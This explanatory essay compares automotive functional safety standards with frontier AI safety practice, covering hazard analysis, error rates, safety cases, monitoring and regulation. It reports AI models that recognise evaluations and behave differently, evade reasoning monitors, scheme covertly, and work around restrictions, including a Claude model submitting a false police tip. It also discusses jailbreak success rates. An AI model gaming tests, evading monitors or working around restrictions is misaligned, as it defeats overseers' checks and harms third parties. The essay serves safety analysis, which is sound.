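A hazard analysis starts from a system's function, but a general-purpose model has no specific function. Google DeepMind's framework instead covers four areas: autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. McDermid and colleagues compare these to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They do not count them as hazards. A model that acquires computers to run copies of itself might use the copies to search for signs of cancer or to draw cats, so the harm depends on what the copies do.

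Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make the same point about biological threats in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. A model's knowledge becomes dangerous when someone has both the intention and the resources to use it. But they accept that some behaviour, such as hiding an ability during tests or undermining oversight, is a concern in any setting. They advise developers to make sure models do not behave this way, and to assess the risk once the use is known. This is a good division of labour, because a deployer could hardly test for such behaviour as thoroughly as the developer.

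SOTIF's exclusion of deliberate abuse cannot carry over, because abuse is the main route to several of the worst outcomes. A low failure rate also gives less protection than it does on the road, because attackers search for failures, while pedestrians do not try to find a posture that the detector misses. If a safeguard fails at random on one harmful request in 10,000, an attacker with a script that tries 10,000 variations has a 63% chance of success, and can then publish the variation that worked.

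Exposure grades are therefore of little use against an attacker, and developers also need security methods. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and think the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. A year earlier, Habli and colleagues had called for closer integration of the two because of the cyber abilities of new models. The earlier position fits general-purpose AI better, because the same weakness can harm a careless user and help an attacker.

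### A scale that ends at one death

The highest severity grade in ISO 26262, S3, would cover both a crash that kills one person and a disaster that kills thousands. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly start their analysis at harms far greater than the minimum for S3. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) defines a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

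Feakins and colleagues object that such thresholds make the analysis inconsistent. A wrongly specified goal is a well-known hazard even when the expected damage is below a billion dollars. A chatbot's flattery could psychologically harm many people without ever appearing in an analysis of catastrophes. A scale with several levels of harm, starting at a single injury, would solve this part of the problem. Makers of single-task products can often borrow such a scale from their own industry.

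The most severe harms are harder to assess. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This does not help if the harm is infinite, because no cost would then be disproportionate. If the harm is counted as finite, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, but the decision then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

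The capability levels in developers' frameworks look similar to ASILs, and Feakins and colleagues suggest developing them into shared industry standards. But an ASIL reflects what could happen in a given vehicle if a function failed, whereas a capability level reflects what a model can do. Each company also currently defines its own levels, while carmakers using ISO 26262 share one table for turning severity, exposure and controllability into a grade.

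### Data that the deployer cannot see

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for tracing requirements for training data to safety requirements, which a company that buys a language model cannot do. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the buyer cannot tell from a list of sources which kinds of case are missing.

The model's developer has the data, but its scale is a problem. Feakins and colleagues conclude that developers cannot completely remove material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from such large collections. Filtering can still reduce it, and a developer could document what it filtered and why. There is no counterpart to a SMIRK-style requirement, such as "pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres", for a model with no defined task.

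Deployers control the examples they use for further training and the documents they let a model search, so they can set requirements for the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of both. But *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* cites a 2023 study by Qi and others in which further training on harmless-looking data changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways. A deployer that trains a model further therefore cannot rely on the supplier's earlier safety tests and has to repeat them.

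Practices for test data carry over best. A bank can write its own test questions, keep them secret from suppliers, as AMLAS recommends for verification data, and report the results separately for each group of customers. Published questions are less useful, because the supplier may have trained the model on them.

### Error rates and models that recognise a test

McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering may set a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in tests of language models. They add that what this difference means depends on how the model is used. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and 20% of attacks succeed, the product fails once in 500,000 requests. If the product attracts attackers, the rate could be thousands of times higher.

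It is much easier to run large numbers of tests on language models than on cars. A developer needs 3 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million fail, according to the zero-event formula. Computers can run 3 million text prompts without the years of driving that a fleet of cars would need. The developer must still grade the answers, though. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce 3,000 cases for people to check, and a grader that misses half of the failures would double the number of trials required.

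The trials must also resemble real use, and even then, average scores can mislead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when models had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Many of the models' errors come and go with the attempt or the wording, unlike those of the pedestrian detector that always misses the same person. If the models had failed on a fixed 3% of the questions, repetition would have left their scores near 97%, but the scores dropped. A deployer can reduce such errors by asking several times and comparing the answers, which would not help with a fixed blind spot. For a single irreversible action, the consistent score is more relevant.

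A more serious problem arises if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), records more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the other tests provide evidence, so to show with confidence 1 − a that the failure rate is below r, developers need

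n = −ln(a) / (r · (1 − q))

clean trials. For a rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, that is 3,000 trials if the model never recognises a test, 30,000 if it recognises 90% of them and 300,000 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Developers do not know q, because a model may recognise a test without leaving any sign of it.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, whereas a language model may learn in training to behave differently when tested. But the remedy may be similar. The EU has since added emissions measurements on public roads to its approval tests, and AI developers can build tests from real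 tasks and check samples of real use.

### Guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that systems should rely on trained models as little as possible because of the uncertainty about them. In their view, engineers must thoroughly understand any critical component, which they cannot do with a large learned model. They would therefore surround the model with simpler components that block dangerous behaviour. In a short later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the field went wrong by shifting its attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

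This works for the battery estimator and for an agent's permissions. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems the guard itself needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A guard for text also needs machine learning, because it has to interpret the text.

One proposal is to use one AI model to check another, which McDermid and colleagues consider especially vulnerable to common-mode failure, where two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 tasks and a second model misses 5% of dangerous answers. If they fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through in one of every 20,000 tasks. If they were trained on the same data and the second model misses 60% of the first one's dangerous answers, one gets through in about every 1,700 tasks. McDermid and colleagues recommend a guard that uses a different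 model and different training data. This is hard to arrange because most developers train their models on much the same internet data.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are another option, and McDermid and colleagues saw some promise in them in early 2025. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports that the model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests, which weakens the case for them. False alarms matter less than in a car, where they can cause a rear-end collision. Most alarms will be wrong because dangerous requests are rare, but a chatbot can delay its answer for a second check.

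#### A general standard for AI in safety functions

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts uses of AI into levels to help decide how much trust each use requires. It applies to all industries.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A language model steers the car |
| A2 | Works in such a system but makes no decisions | A model diagnoses faulty sensors |
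| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop such a system | A model drafts a hazard analysis |
| C | Affects a safety function indirectly | A route planner changes how often the emergency brake must act |
| D | Has no effect on safety functions, because engineers have separated it from them | A chatbot recommends restaurants |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they cover only part of the task, but developers can fill the gap with additional methods. In Class III, no known methods can fill the gap. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III, and a large language model with an open-ended task fits Class III better. ISO/IEC knew of no suitable methods for Class III at any usage level except D.

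A company that takes this seriously can either separate the model from every safety function or narrow the task until additional methods are adequate and the model moves to Class II. ISO says the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to levels A1, A2 and C, so a carmaker that wants a language model to steer would be working at the level with the least support.

TR 5469 is less useful for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. It covers safety functions, which keep equipment in a safe state, but does not cover inherently safe design. ISO/IEC also warns that some decisions are too complex for a technical supervisor, and that a human supervisor can make matters worse. In its example, a driver who does not know about black ice wonders why the car is going so slowly and takes over.

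TR 5469 contains no requirements because it is a Technical Report, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that developers are to use Part 1 of TS 22440 together with existing functional safety standards. Work on that part began in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC page.

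### Safety cases for frontier models

The safety case is the idea that general-purpose AI borrows most directly from safety engineering. Britain's nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four types of argument that a safety case for advanced AI could use.

| Argument | Claim | Main weakness |
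|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may fail to bring out an ability |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent one | An attacker or the model may get round them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It may behave differently in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser considers the model safe | The adviser may share the model's blind spots |

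"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four broad types of safety argument. It rates 16 more specific arguments by how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The simplest of the four types to argue is inability, meaning that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but developers will no longer be able to argue this as models improve.

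Feakins and colleagues criticise this line of work for starting too late. They say it treats a model as safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one step. A safety case for a model should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the release and the years until the model is withdrawn. For instance, it might record whether managers considered the risks of a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

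The criticism is fair, although part of the difference is unavoidable. Engine designers choose a blade's thickness and can calculate its strength, whereas a model's abilities emerge from training and developers discover many of them only by testing. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest aims to achieve with frontier models. They suggest that companies could instead apply it to how they use the model in a product.

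The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) by Habli and colleagues links four arguments, which cover ethical trade-offs, the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. For a car with a voice assistant, the AI company would supply most of the evidence for the general-purpose model and the carmaker most of the evidence for the system. This makes it easier to spot missing evidence and decide who should supply it. But the BIG argument sets no limits on risk, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems.

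Feakins and colleagues illustrate how developers treat remaining risk, using work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. A new training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may then accept the remaining risk. A carmaker would have to state what the 1% is a percentage of and how often such situations occur in use. It would also have to convince an approval authority that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas the AI developer, which profits from the release, decides this itself. The true reduction may also be smaller if the model recognised some of the tests as tests.

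Safety cases can also turn into paperwork that does little for safety, as an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and say that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts on frontier AI disagree about safety cases too. Writing one forces researchers to state their assumptions, but having to argue for safety may also tempt them to look only for supporting evidence.

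One possible remedy is for a separate team to write a "risk case" against the system. McDermid and colleagues thought this could have considerable merit, but Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected the method. The question is unsettled even within one research group, since Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers. Assurance 2.0, the method that Chen and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, offers a compromise. Developers record objections, called defeaters, inside the safety case and must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

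### Reports from the field

Field monitoring should be the easiest tool to transfer. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record the failure, but a company that hosts a language model can keep the full text of its inputs and outputs. The company can search millions of conversations for a newly discovered failure and correct the model for every user at once. None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer sees no logs and cannot recall the copies.

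Even a developer with full access can be slow to notice its model's unintended actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken such actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026).

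Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and the report is the kind of disclosure that field monitoring should produce. But these actions happened in the company's own tests and internal work, where it had every record. Similar actions are likely to be harder to detect in a customer's system, and outsiders are poorly placed to help detect them. School bus cameras in Austin recorded Waymo's cars driving past, but a website owner who receives a false message may never learn that a model sent it.

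Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much as a carmaker restricts the conditions in which a function may operate. Blocking the connection is a stronger measure than instructing the model not to use it, because the block works even if the model does not follow instructions.

### What the law asks of frontier developers

Three sets of rules now cover parts of what a carmaker's safety case contains. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

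| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Driverless car in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Published framework | Published framework | Framework and a report on each model | Safety concept and safety management system |
| Approval before release | No | No | No, but the EU's AI Office receives the report | Yes |
| Limit on risk | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer's own, with reasons | One death per 10 million hours, or a justified alternative |
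| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As the approval rules set out |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. For each model, developers must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The two state laws put more emphasis on public disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, which gives public commitments the force that Koopman found missing in the car industry. The possibility of a fine might also lead a cautious company to promise less.

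The largest gap is in independent checks. An approval authority for driverless cars audits the manufacturer and can refuse approval, but neither California's nor New York's law gives a regulator those powers over AI developers. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors will need criteria to audit against, and general-purpose models have no equivalent of ISO 26262 or even ISO/PAS 8800.

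The reporting duties also have a high severity threshold. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the false tip in Philadelphia would probably not count. Aviation and car regulators learn a lot from events in which nobody was hurt. A lower threshold would produce many more reports, but it would reveal patterns, such as models working around restrictions, before they cause serious harm.

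### The lesson on pace

ISO 26262 came out in 2011. The Waterloo group listed its gaps in 2017, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed seven years later, in 2024. ISO registered Parts 1 and 2 of the replacement only in 2026. If frontier AI also took seven years to get from a detailed proposal to a first specification, counting from Clymer and colleagues' proposal in March 2024, the specification would appear in 2031.

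Some of the delay was useful. In 2017 nobody had a tested method for arguing that a data set was good enough, so a standard written then would have contained little guidance on data. Carmakers could also wait because they already had functional safety standards, approval of whole vehicles in many countries and, in most cars, a driver who could step in. General-purpose AI has reached more than a billion users without a comparable set of older rules.

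The models also change faster than the committees work, and evidence collected on one version applies less well to the next. A standard that prescribed tests for particular models would be out of date by the time it was published. The most lasting parts of the automotive work are more general: tracing each requirement to a hazard, stating assumptions, withholding test data from the developers, and reporting known weaknesses to whoever builds the wider system. Frontier developers could adopt these practices now, before a committee agrees on error rates.

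A Publicly Available Specification requires less consensus than a full international standard and lasts at most six years, which makes it a useful precedent for general-purpose AI. A similar document for frontier models could define what counts as an incident and what a safety case must contain, with an early expiry date for anything that depends on current technology. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it would still need to take its limit on acceptable risk from another source.
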